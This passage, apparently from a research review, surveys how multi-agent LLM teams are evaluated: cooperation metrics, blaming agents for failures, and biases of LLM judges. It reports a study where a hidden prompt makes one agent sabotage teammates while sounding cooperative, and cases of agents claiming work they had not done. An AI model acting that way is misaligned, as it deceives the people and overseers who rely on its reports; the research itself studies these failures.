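At level 1, the ten models rank in the same order on success and on progress, except that two tie on success. This is unsurprising, because the progress score measures how far each agent got through a correct solution, and neither agent can finish the dish alone.

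To do without a judge, someone has to list every correct solution in advance. If a team finds a valid route that isn't on the list, the program treats its actions as unnecessary. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a complete list becomes impractical in more complicated environments. This probably applies to *AgentWorld*, since ten agents can gather and exchange materials in a huge number of workable orders.

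### Success without cooperation

The kitchen in *Collab-Overcooked* forces the agents to cooperate. Researchers have since removed that requirement to see what successful teams do when cooperation is optional.

*Theory of Scene* (2026) uses an open version of the kitchen in which both agents know the recipe and can reach every station. It also removes the action for sending requests, so the agents can't address each other. Nearly every method it tested still delivered the dish on almost every attempt. Success rates no longer distinguished the methods, so the study compared the number of dishes delivered in 50 steps.

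*Beyond Task Success*, a 2026 ICML paper, added layouts to *Collab-Overcooked* in which either agent can complete the task alone, though cooperation can save time. The study tested models from three families in different pairings and tracked how the agents' actions depended on one another and what their messages led to.

Teams with high success rates often coordinated inefficiently. They took unnecessary actions, made requests that their partners answered late or never, and had to be corrected by the program that checks whether an action is allowed. Results also depended strongly on which model took which role. Getting the agents to reason about what their partner knows or intends improved some measures but didn't reliably fix the problems.

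Biswas and colleagues point out that when a trained agent works with a person, the person can make up for an idle or unresponsive agent, and the shared reward then hides the agent's failure.

Biswas and colleagues count useful hand-offs, in which one player's action makes the other's possible. *AgentWorld* has GPT-4.1 judge nearly the same thing, but here a program can determine it exactly from a list of facts about each moment of the game, such as what is on the counter. In preliminary experiments, including this measure in the agents' training increased useful hand-offs without harming performance, so a team can learn to cooperate more without necessarily performing better.

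Teams can succeed without communicating even in *AgentWorld*, where tasks are meant to require more than any one agent's skills and resources. With chat disabled, teams of Gemini 3 Flash agents solved 22.9% of tasks. A single agent that received every role and item solved 28.6%. Both percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 35, so these tests probably used a 35-task subset on which ordinary Gemini teams solved 54.3%. Communication therefore helps, but a successful run doesn't prove that it mattered in that run.

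### Cooperation that costs more than it gains

Teams can also meet the requirements of cooperation more reliably while achieving less. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) defines cooperation by the constraints that a joint task imposes. Agents may have to be in the right places (spatial), act at the same time (temporal), take part in sufficient numbers with the right abilities (participation), or have the necessary tools and materials first (dependency). For example, if a block is too heavy for two agents, three have to stand on the same side and push together. A program can check whether agents meet these constraints without judging how cooperative they seem.

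In one of the two environments Yang and colleagues used, teams gathered resources and crafted tools, and scored more for resources that required better tools and more agents. The researchers compared agents that acted without sending messages, agents that followed a leader, and agents that took turns discussing their plans before acting. The table shows averages over five runs for teams of six GPT-5.4 agents. The last two columns measure how far the agents fell short of the constraints when they attempted a task, so lower is better.

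| Organisation | Score | Messages | Spatial shortfall | Dependency shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No messages | 691.4 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Leader | 230.4 | 58.0 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Discussion in turn | 34.6 | 36.6 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The teams that discussed their plans satisfied the constraints best but scored about a twentieth as much as the silent ones. One reason is that each run limited real time as well as game steps, so time spent talking left less for acting. The silent teams completed an average of 68 steps, compared with 21 for the teams that took turns.

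The silent teams also scored about six times as much per step. Yang and colleagues observed that agents in a discussion tended to follow earlier speakers, which made them less likely to move on to more valuable resources. This may also explain some of the difference in how often teams broke constraints, because a team that attempts only easy tasks has fewer chances to break them.

These results vary a lot between runs and don't show that communication is always a bad idea. Teams of six GPT-5.4-mini agents averaged 141.8 points with a leader and 86.8 without messages, although five runs are too few to be confident about a gap of that size. With a looser time limit, discussion might also have hurt GPT-5.4's performance much less.

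### When the judge and the outcome disagree

Suppose two cooks in the open kitchen ignore each other but deliver a lot of soup, and a judge rates their cooperation 1 out of 5. The rating describes the cooks correctly, but using it to predict the outcome would give a badly wrong answer. A judge that gave a high rating to Yang and colleagues' discussion teams would also be wrong about the score, but might be right about how well the agents had aligned their plans.

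A judgment of cooperation can therefore fail to match the joint outcome either because the judge misread the behaviour or because cooperation had little effect on success in that task. Telling these apart requires a separate measure of cooperation, such as useful hand-offs or satisfied constraints. If the judgment doesn't match that measure either, the judge probably misread the behaviour. If it does match, but teams that cooperate more don't achieve more, a more accurate judge won't predict the outcome any better.

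Few studies collect holistic ratings, results and an independent count of how the agents depended on one another. *MultiAgentBench*, for example, lacks the count, so it is hard to say whether its judge overrated the talkative Minecraft team or correctly scored good plans that the agents couldn't carry out.

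## Naming the agent responsible for a failure

*AgentWorld*'s backward search starts from a success, so it is little help to a developer whose team of agents keeps failing. That developer needs to know which agent went wrong, and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can identify both from the log of a failed run. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 such logs from 127 teams of language-model agents. In each log, people marked the agent responsible for the failure and the step where it went wrong.

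The teams tried to answer practical questions with tools such as a web browser. An algorithm assembled 126 of the teams, each for one question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an agent called the Orchestrator instructs specialists such as the WebSurfer. These logs have up to 130 steps.

### Decisive errors

A failed run often contains several mistakes. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a team looking for the two US presidential birthplaces that are farthest apart. Code correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error ended up in the final answer. An agent that later repeated "Quincy" would also be wrong, but correcting that agent would not prevent the team's failure.

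Zhang and colleagues call an error *decisive* if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Everything before the error stays the same, and the later steps adjust to the correction. If several errors qualify, they blame the earliest:

blamed step = the earliest step *t* such that the run failed, but would have succeeded with step *t* corrected

This is a claim about a run that never happened. The log records what the team did after the misreading, but not what it would have done with the right birthplaces. The team might have made a different mistake. Three experts spent 84 hours in total judging this from the logs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed.

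The definition is also unclear about how later steps change once a mistake is corrected. Zhang and colleagues say that these steps adjust "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this would make the first mistake in any log decisive, even a harmless one, because correcting it would remove all the later mistakes too. A more sensible reading is that the other agents respond to the corrected step as they normally would, but then the annotator has to predict their behaviour.

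### Three ways to question the judge

Zhang and colleagues presented the logs to the judge in three ways:

- **All at once:** the judge reads the whole log, then names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the judge reads one more step at a time and says whether it contains a mistake. The first "yes" ends the process, so the judge never reads the rest.
- **Binary search:** the judge reads the whole log and picks the half that contains the mistake. It then reads only that half and picks again, until one step is left.

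The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o, the main judge. Each cell lists the percentage when the judge was given the correct answer to the team's question, then the percentage when it wasn't.

| Method | Agent, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, generated teams | Step, Magentic-One |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 54.3 / 51.1 | 55.2 / 53.4 | 12.5 / 13.5 | 5.3 / 3.5 |
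| Step by step | 35.2 / 26.0 | 34.5 / 32.8 | 25.5 / 15.3 | 7.0 / 8.8 |
| Binary search | 44.1 / 30.1 | 51.7 / 36.2 | 24.0 / 16.6 | 6.9 / 6.9 |

The study's headline results are 53.5% accuracy in naming the agent, using the all-at-once method, and 14.2% in finding the step, using the step-by-step method. Both are averages over the four settings. Random guessing would average about 21% for agents and 12% for steps, so the judge was much better than chance at naming the agent but barely better at finding the step. The all-at-once judge averaged 8.7% on steps, worse than guessing.

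A judge that reads the whole log can compare all the agents before naming one, which helps it name the right agent. But it then has to locate a single step in a long text, which language models often do badly. A judge that reads the log one step at a time doesn't have to search for the step, because each judgment applies to a known one. However, it can't take into account whether a later agent repaired the mistake, and if it stops too early, it names whichever agent was acting at the time.

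Agent accuracy is also a looser measure than step accuracy, because a judge can pick the wrong turn and still name the right agent if, for example, the WebSurfer takes several turns in a row. The all-at-once judge often picked a step close to the right one. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the marked step, the all-at-once judge scored 43% on Magentic-One's logs and the step-by-step judge scored 34%.

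The judge did better when it combined the two methods, first naming an agent from the whole log and then checking only that agent's steps. It found 12.3% of Magentic-One's decisive steps this way, compared with 7.9% with the step-by-step method alone. But the combination used almost nine times as much text as reading the log once.

The judge was more useful for finding patterns across many logs. All three methods correctly identified the WebSurfer as the agent most often responsible for Magentic-One's failures, even though they were wrong about many individual runs. In other work, too, language-model judges have been more reliable about systems than about single items.

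### Long logs and known answers

Accuracy fell as the logs got longer, and it fell faster for naming the decisive step than for naming the responsible agent. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, the three methods almost never found the decisive step.

Compounding errors explain part of this. If a step-by-step judge wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, it has only a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of reaching a decisive error at step 41. Binary search has a similar problem, because one wrong choice discards the half that contains the error. A judge that picked the right half 80% of the time would find the right step in a 64-step log about 26% of the time (0.8⁶).

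Judges usually did better when they knew the correct answer to the team's question, especially when they read the log step by step or by binary search. Judges given the whole log at once gained less, probably because they could already see how the run ended. Zhang and colleagues' table shows three exceptions, all in identifying the step, although they write that the answer helped in every case. Binary search was equally accurate on Magentic-One with and without the answer. Accuracy was slightly lower with the answer for all at once on the generated teams and for step by step on Magentic-One, where the difference was a single log.

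The setting where the judge isn't given the answer is more relevant to open-ended work. In that setting, the step-by-step judge did worse than chance on the generated teams at identifying either the agent or the step responsible for a failure.

### Newer judges

Current models do far better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on part of Who&When.

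| Judge | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

These percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 logs from generated teams and 28 from Magentic-One, so the gap between the two Opus models in finding the decisive step in Magentic-One's logs is probably one log. The comparison with GPT-4o is rough for the same reason. But the improvement is too large to be chance, so the 14.2% figure no longer describes what a good judge can do. These judges still miss the decisive step in most of the long logs.

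The contrast between the methods also changed when Guo and colleagues ran eight methods with one judge, a model called Jev that chooses from a list of options, without giving it the correct answers. Of the three original methods, reading all at once was the best at naming both agents and steps on the generated teams, and the worst at both on Magentic-One. The split between agents and steps was therefore at least partly due to GPT-4o.

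A method can still be good at identifying the responsible agent but bad at identifying the step. ErrorProbe, which proposes explanations for a failure and then checks them, had the highest agent accuracy of the eight methods on Magentic-One (63.8%) but tied for the lowest step accuracy (20.7%).

### Better judges or better logs

Some of the progress since 2025 comes from changing what the judge reads. The clearest evidence comes from comparisons that use the same judge and change only how the material is presented.

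Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, numbered the steps in the all-at-once prompt and added a short reminder of the guidance that the human annotators had followed. With these two small changes, GPT-4o's step accuracy on Magentic-One's logs rose from 6% to 24%. Some of its earlier errors may have come from miscounting the steps.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, shortened the logs instead. They trained a small network on successful runs, used it to find the most unusual 20% of steps in a failed run, and showed the judge only those steps and their immediate neighbours. Guo and colleagues kept the full log but added notes to selected hand-offs, recording whether the receiving agent had used the information properly. These notes should flag errors like the one in which an agent changed Braintree to Quincy.

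| Judge | Logs | Change | Step accuracy before | Step accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Magentic-One | Numbered steps and guidance | 6% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | All | Shortened log | 16.3% | 29.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | All | Shortened log | 32.6% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5-plus | All | Shortened log | 31.5% | 39.7% |
| Jev | Magentic-One | Notes on hand-offs | 24.1% | 31.0% |
| Jev | Generated teams | Notes on hand-offs | 50.0% | 54.0% |

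Only the change to GPT-4o's prompt is purely a matter of presentation. The shortened logs also reflect some analysis of the failure by the small network, and the notes reflect some by Jev itself.

Changing the judge can matter just as much. With the same full logs, Claude Sonnet 4 found twice as many decisive steps as GPT-5. Specialised training can also make up for a judge's small size. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 2,500 labelled failures. In the comparison by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, AgenTracer scored 32.1%, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.

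Zheng and colleagues gave the 2026 models the logs without any such filtering, so the models' high scores probably come mostly from better judging. But GPT-4o scored 24% when given the correct answers, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 25%, so the newer models can't be credited with the whole gain over the original study.

Zheng and colleagues argue that small judges' internal activations contain information about failures that is missing from their answers. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to find the decisive step from these activations. For Qwen 2.5 7B on the generated teams, the probe was right 47.6% of the time, while the best prompt got 14.3%. They then raised the model's accuracy to 30.2% by strengthening, as it answered, the link between the parts that attend to the failing step and the parts that produce the answer.

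The second result is good evidence that the model wasn't using all the information it had. The probe's score is harder to interpret, because a probe learns from labelled logs and can pick up regularities in the labels. Xu and Gao (2026) show in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that these regularities can be strong. A classifier that saw only each turn's position, length, role and formatting found the marked turn in 63% of 320 natural failures from another collection. Xu and Gao didn't test Who&When, but its labels could have similar patterns.

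### Whether the labels are right

An accuracy of 50% is hard to judge if the labels are doubtful. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When logs and considered the label uncertain in 14. On those 14, GPT-4o chose the labeled step 24% of the time and GPT-5 chose it 7% of the time. On the other 15, they scored 44% and 53%.

In nine of the uncertain logs, the team had tried several plans in turn, each with its own fatal mistake. In seven, the reviewers couldn't find a clear error at the marked step. In five, two agents shared the fault, so blaming either one alone misses the failure of coordination. For example, the Orchestrator told the WebSurfer to click on a control that didn't exist, and the WebSurfer clicked on an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. Some logs had more than one of these problems.

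Human annotators also agree more about which agent caused a failure than about which step did. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a later benchmark, annotators' first independent labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats annotators' differing explanations of a failure as information worth keeping.

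A more direct check is to correct the suspected step and run the team again. Ma and colleagues did this by editing the Orchestrator's plans or instructions. Between 18% and 28% of Magentic-One's failed attempts then succeeded, depending on the dataset, as did 49% of a different system's failures on mathematics problems. This tests a judge's blame against the team's result rather than against opinion. But agents behave differently from run to run, so one success could be luck. The reruns also left many of the judge's explanations neither confirmed nor refuted. Ma and colleagues found that several different corrections could each make the same failed run succeed, so a failure may have no single cause.

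Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, has over 12,000 failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), each was made by inserting an error into a successful run, and the result was kept only if the run then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but the inserted errors are much easier to spot than natural ones. Reading each run all at once, Jev found 78.7% of the inserted errors in Magentic-One's runs, compared with 24.1% of the natural errors in Who&When.

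Xu and Gao suggest one reason. For two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, a simple word-based classifier found 95% to 100% of the inserted errors. It read each step in isolation, so it must have relied on wording alone. GPT-4.1 found only 59% in one of those systems. Models that Xu and Gao trained on that system's labels scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when extra reasoning text appeared after the error. In the original logs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the error, and the trained models had learned to rely on that.

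The scoring rule can also make a judge look better than it is. In Aegis, a benchmark where several agents may be at fault, blaming every agent scores 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When an answer must name exactly the agents at fault, blaming every agent scores 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 20.7%.

### Naming the type of failure

A judge can also classify a failure by type without identifying the agent responsible. The best-known scheme for this comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that the scheme has 14 types of failure, based on more than 1,600 traces, and that the 2025 study found coordination breakdowns and system design flaws to be as harmful as individual models' errors.

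Classification is easier because the judge only has to recognise a pattern in the log, not work out a counterfactual. A judge can see that the Orchestrator and the WebSurfer misunderstood each other, for instance, without knowing which of them to blame. This may be why people and judges agreed on about four-fifths of the teamwork labels in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, much better than any judge has done at identifying the decisive steps in Who&When.

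However, agreement on the type of failure doesn't show that the failure affected the result. A frequent type could be harmless, and fixing it then wouldn't change the team's success rate.

### When teammates do the blaming

Agents can also judge one another early enough to act on the judgment. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) studied teams of four GPT-5.4-mini agents in a version of Overcooked. In some games, a hidden prompt made one player act harmfully while still sending cooperative messages. The harmful player either broke its promises, took over other players' jobs or left half-finished ingredients in inconvenient places.

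The others named the harmful player in most games but were much less likely to say in the same message what had gone wrong. The last two columns give the average number of soups served under two prompts. The ordinary prompt told players to point out bottlenecks. The stronger one also told them to identify who was responsible.

| Harmful behaviour | Named | Named with a diagnosis | Soups, ordinary prompt | Soups, stronger prompt |
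| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Breaks promises | 90% | 61% | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Takes over jobs | 88% | 54% | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Misplaces ingredients | 97% | 31% | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The percentages leave out how often players blamed an innocent teammate, so they aren't accuracy rates. A team that accused everyone would score 100%. Under the stronger prompt, players on teams with no harmful member blamed each other for ordinary delays. Each accusation interrupted both the speaker and the accused, and these teams served 37.5% fewer soups.

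Heo and colleagues conclude that teams recover when a player names the culprit and diagnoses the problem in one message. Teams recovered most clearly from the promise-breaker, for which such messages were most common, but this correlation doesn't show that the messages caused the recovery. A broken promise may be easier both to diagnose and to work around. The harmful player never changed its behaviour, so blaming it could help only if the other players reorganised. They often did so with the promise-breaker, and in nearly half of their corrections the speaker took on the work instead of giving the culprit an order.

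The stronger prompt is better evidence that blame can change the result, because Heo and colleagues varied it deliberately. The evidence that it harms healthy teams looks solid. It is less certain that it helps teams with a player who misplaces ingredients, because elsewhere they report an average of 4.7 soups over 90 games for the same behaviour under the ordinary prompt. Compared with that average, teams gained almost nothing from the stronger prompt.

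## How the evidence shown to the judge changes its verdict

Shortened or annotated logs helped judges find the step where a team went wrong. The material a judge reads can also affect whether its rating is related to success at all. *GAUGE* provides the clearest evidence. It studies one agent serving a simulated customer, not a team, but it has ratings and verified results for the same conversations.

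A language model plays the customer, with one of several personalities (such as impatient or anxious), and asks the agent to change an order or rebook a flight. The agent looks up and edits records through tool calls. Afterwards, a program compares the database with the state that the task required. In the retail tasks a language model also checks some of the agent's statements, but this changed the result in only 4.5% of the runs where it applied, so success hardly depends on how the conversation sounded.

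### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

Three people rated 150 of these conversations from 1 to 7. They saw only the messages a customer would see, and their instructions were to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics". They agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.79). Ratings from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 correlated with the panel's at 0.85 and 0.83, about as closely as the people's ratings correlated with each other's.

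The correlation between the panel's satisfaction ratings and success was −0.147. The agent failed in 23 of the 40 conversations that the panel rated 5 or more (57.5%), and in 86 of all 150 (57.3%), so a high rating did not help predict success. The AUC was 0.44, where 0.5 is chance. With only 40 highly rated conversations, their true failure rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 73%, but a strong positive relationship would be very unlikely to produce these figures. Ratings of respect, clarity and helpfulness predicted success no better.

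Nobody had asked the raters whether the task succeeded, so it would be a mistake to use their answers as a proxy for success.

Conversations that stopped too early show this most clearly. The rated conversations seem to come from twelve versions of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, four of them deliberately crippled. One of the crippled versions could take only six steps per conversation and never completed a task. The panel still gave its conversations an average of 4.6 out of 7, evidently because the agent sounded helpful until it was cut off. The three versions that the study classed as good averaged between 3.2 and 4.2, even though they succeeded about two-thirds of the time. Each average probably covers only a dozen or so conversations, so I wouldn't read much into the exact order.

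A program can catch this failure by checking whether the conversation finished, but only 3.5% of the 1,485 failures in the study's main set were of this kind. The rest ended normally with the wrong result.

### A judge that sees the tool calls

The main set contains about 3,700 conversations from 25 agents, which are models from six providers at different settings. Claude Opus 4.8 rated them under two prompts. A conversation counts as accepted in the table if it scored at least 5 out of 7.

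| | Satisfaction judge | Policy judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role | A shopper who has just finished the chat | A supervisor deciding whether the agent is fit for release |
| Evidence | The messages a customer would see | The whole transcript, including tool calls and the customer's goal |
| Question | How did the conversation feel? | Did the agent follow policy and resolve the task? |
| Failures among accepted conversations | 32.7% | 20.0% |
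| AUC | 0.49 | 0.73 |

The agents failed in 40.2% of all these conversations. They failed half as often in the conversations that the policy judge approved. In those that the satisfaction judge approved, they failed slightly less often than they did overall, although that judge's AUC was no better than chance.

The policy judge's 20.0% and the panel's 57.5% are not directly comparable because they come from different conversations. On what appears to be the panel's own sample, the policy judge accepted 63 conversations, of which 30 (47.6%) had failed, compared with a base failure rate of 57.3%. That is an improvement, but a much smaller one than the gap between 20.0% and 57.5% suggests.

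*GAUGE* credits the better performance to the evidence, but its design can't establish this because the two prompts also differ in role and question. Separating these effects would take at least two more judges, one answering the shopper's question with the full transcript and one answering the supervisor's question with only the visible messages. The question can matter by itself, since Pires and colleagues shifted judges' norms by adding one instruction to the same facts.

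Three conversations in the study suggest that both matter:

- **An airline booking:** The agent confirmed a rebooking, the customer thanked it, and the satisfaction judge gave 7 out of 7. The booking didn't match the one the task required. GPT-5.4, with the policy prompt and the tool calls, gave 1. The visible messages sounded like a success, so the extra evidence was probably essential.
- **A maths lesson:** In a second dataset, a tutor helped with a problem in which 11 players each pass to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out 30 passes per player, then gave the total as 165 instead of 330. A person rated the lesson 10 out of 10 and the satisfaction judge gave 7 out of 7, but the policy judge gave 1. The error was in plain view, so the question probably mattered more than the evidence.
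- **A T-shirt order:** The agent said it had changed all the customer's pending orders but had missed one. The policy judge had the tool calls and the right question, and still gave 7 out of 7.

I expect the basic problem to carry over to teams, because agents can claim in messages to have done things that the tool calls and final state show they didn't do. In *MultiAgentBench*, the Minecraft team with the best coordination score placed almost no blocks correctly, which fits this pattern. *GAUGE* doesn't measure how much showing tool calls helps when judging teams. Its conversations average 31 messages and 8.6 tool calls. In a much longer team trace, a judge may overlook the decisive record even when it is shown, as happened with the T-shirts.

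### Better evidence and close rankings

The satisfaction judge was useless for picking out successful conversations, but it ranked the agents fairly well. The table shows how often each judge ranked the less successful of two agents higher. In a close pair, the agents' success rates differ by less than 10 percentage points.

| | Close pairs | Other pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction judge | 30% | 10% |
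| Policy judge | 31% | 1% |

The satisfaction judge ordered about 84% of all pairs correctly, and the policy judge about 90%. The policy judge did better only on the easy comparisons. Its extra evidence made no difference when the agents were of similar quality.

The judge may have correctly identified the better agent in some of the cases counted as errors. Each agent's success rate usually has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so a difference of less than 10 points between two agents can easily be noise.

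### Showing the judge what other agents said

A judge of a team usually reads the members' opinions as well as their final answer. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, tested whether those opinions affect the judge's rating when the answer stays the same.

A model answered a question in one to three sentences, then saw answers from six invented people and answered again. These six answers were all correct, all wrong in the same way, or evenly split. Judges rated the truthfulness of the model's second answer from 1 to 5, once by itself and once alongside the six people's answers. Kwon and colleagues ran the same kind of check by scrambling payoffs.

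Holding the answer fixed was necessary because the peers also changed the model's answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a classifier estimated how strongly each answer endorsed a particular wrong claim. The average estimate was 14.2% when the model answered again without peers, 32.6% after six wrong peers and 9.0% after six correct ones. If a judge had rated only the second answers with the peers in view, a low score could have reflected either a worse answer or the judge's reaction to the peers.

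Guerra and colleagues summarised each judge's reaction with a sensitivity parameter, γ:

rating tendency = α × (answer quality − β) + γ × *d*

Here α is how sharply the judge separates good answers from bad ones, and β is how strict it is. The last term applies only when the judge sees the peers, and *d* is 1 if they are all correct, 0 if they are split and −1 if they are all wrong. A judge with a positive γ gives higher ratings when it sees correct peers and lower ratings when it sees wrong ones. A negative γ means the opposite, and a γ of zero means the peers don't affect its ratings.

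| Judge | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | +0.64 | +0.32 | +0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.01 | +0.26 | +0.46 |
| GPT-4o | −0.10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.17 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.45 |

These numbers are on a logistic scale and are easier to interpret as probabilities. If a TruthfulQA answer has an even chance of getting a 4 or 5 when the judge sees it alone, adding six correct peers changes that chance to 65% for Mistral-7B and 42% for Gemma-2-9B. With six wrong peers instead, the chance is 35% for Mistral-7B and 58% for Gemma-2-9B.

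The choice of judge could therefore decide the result of a comparison. If a well-informed team and a misled team reached equally good answers, Mistral-7B would tend to rate the well-informed team higher, while Gemma-2-9B would tend to rate the misled team higher. Averaging the two judges' ratings might hide the problem, because their opposite tendencies would partly cancel out.

γ doesn't show that a judge follows the majority. The model doesn't record whether the answer under review agrees with the peers, so a judge might lower its rating because a correct answer contradicts six people, or because an incorrect one repeats them.

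Judges separated right answers from wrong ones more sharply when the prompt included the correct answer. Guerra and colleagues gave the four open models (all but the two GPT models) answers already known to be right or wrong. Without the correct answer in the prompt, the judges gave the right answers an average of 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32. With it, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. The instructions also changed, from rating truthfulness to rating consistency with the correct answer, so this is another case where the added evidence may not explain the whole difference. Supplying the correct answer is also of little use for open-ended team tasks that have no answer key.

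Most of these judges are small, older models, although GPT-5.4-mini is recent and still reacted to the peers. The bigger limitation is that the peers were invented people giving one-line answers. In a real team trace, messages also contain measurements, plans and requests, so hiding them would remove evidence along with social pressure. The same judges might not react in the same direction there. Researchers can still easily apply the test to real traces by having the judge rate the same final result with and without the discussion that produced it.

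### Models that grade one another

In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write questions, answer all of them and score one another's answers from 1 to 10. To check whether correct answers got higher scores, they repeated the judging on two benchmarks with known answers.

Across the twelve models, the average score from peers correlated with accuracy at 0.90 on TruthfulQA and 0.87 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The scores models gave themselves correlated with accuracy at only 0.54 on TruthfulQA.

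This is good evidence that peer scores can rank models by correctness, at least when the models' answers can be checked against general knowledge or arithmetic. The comparison with self-scores is not entirely fair, because each peer score averages eleven judges while each self-score comes from one, and the models differ in how generously they mark. Comparing self-scores with a single peer's scores would show how much of the gap comes from judging oneself.

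Peer scores were a weaker guide for single answers. On 540 answers to the models' own questions, they correlated at 0.52 with ratings by one of the study's authors. The tasks were different and only one person rated the answers, so the drop from 0.90 can't be attributed entirely to scoring single answers instead of models, but it fits the pattern in *GAUGE*.

Margalit and colleagues also varied what the judges could see:

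- **Identity:** Showing the names of the models raised some models' scores and lowered others'.
- **Order:** When the answers always appeared in the same order, the model in first place scored 0.39 points higher than when the order was random. The same model was always first, so this could be a reaction to that model's answers and not a general advantage of going first.
- **Self-evaluation:** Most models gave their own answers higher scores than their peers did, but several did not.

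*GAUGE* found a related effect between model families. Relative to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 scored Claude agents 0.75 points higher than it scored other agents. This could mean that Opus favours Claude models or that GPT-5.5 marks them down. Both judges still gave their top three places to OpenAI's models, although a Claude model had the highest success rate.

Hiding names and shuffling the order are easy precautions that make sense for teams too. They may work less well there, because an agent's role and writing style can reveal which model it is. *Agents-as-Peers* tested judgments of separate answers, so it doesn't show whether teammates can score one another's contributions to shared work.

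### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

Researchers often respond to doubts about a judge by adding more judges, but several judges can make the same error or all measure something other than the outcome.

In *GAUGE*, averaging the scores of four policy judges left the error rate on close pairs at 31%, the same as for the best-ranking judge alone. *GAUGE* attributes this to the judges making the same mistakes, but they didn't share all of them. There were 60 close pairs that at least one of five scoring methods got wrong, but only 4 that all five got wrong.

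*Right Answers, Wrong States*, a study of teams, illustrates the second problem. In its main tests, each member holds part of a patient's record or part of the information about a disaster. One member's information is misleading, and so are some of the facts everyone shares. The team has to identify the misled member, write an accurate summary of the situation and answer a multiple-choice question.

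The three judges that ranked seven set-ups identically scored the summaries. Each judge received a list of true and false facts and marked which ones a summary contained. A summary's score is the share of facts it handled correctly, by including true ones and leaving out false ones. This task is much narrower than rating collaboration as a whole, and people can check the judgments. GPT-4o's verdicts on single facts agreed with two people's at kappas of 0.76 and 0.68, while the two people agreed with each other at 0.84.

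The table compares the summary scores with the share of questions answered correctly for six of the seven set-ups on the healthcare tasks. It omits the seventh, which had access to all the reliable information. "Checked" teams used ReGround, a procedure that settles conflicts between members and verifies the shared facts before the team answers.

| Team | GPT-4o as judge | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | Qwen3-235B as judge | Questions correct |
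| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, checked | 82% | 80% | 81% | 89% |
| GPT-4o, checked | 73% | 71% | 73% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B, checked | 66% | 63% | 63% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, ordinary | 44% | 40% | 41% | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B, ordinary | 42% | 38% | 38% | 64% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary | 28% | 22% | 22% | 65% |

All three judges put the checked GPT-4o team far ahead of the ordinary Gemini team, even though the Gemini team answered more questions correctly. The judges ranked the teams in the same order, and that order has a rank correlation of 0.71 with the ranking by correct answers, so it is a fair guide. But the judges' agreement didn't reveal the mismatch, because it shows only that the choice among these three judges made no difference to the ranking.

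The identical rankings are also weaker evidence of agreement because most of the set-ups are so far apart. On individual cases, two judges' scores differed by about 13 percentage points on average, so the judges were much less interchangeable for scoring single runs. The study also didn't ask its judges how well a team cooperated, and agreement about which facts a summary contains doesn't imply agreement about cooperation.

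### Correct answers from faulty information

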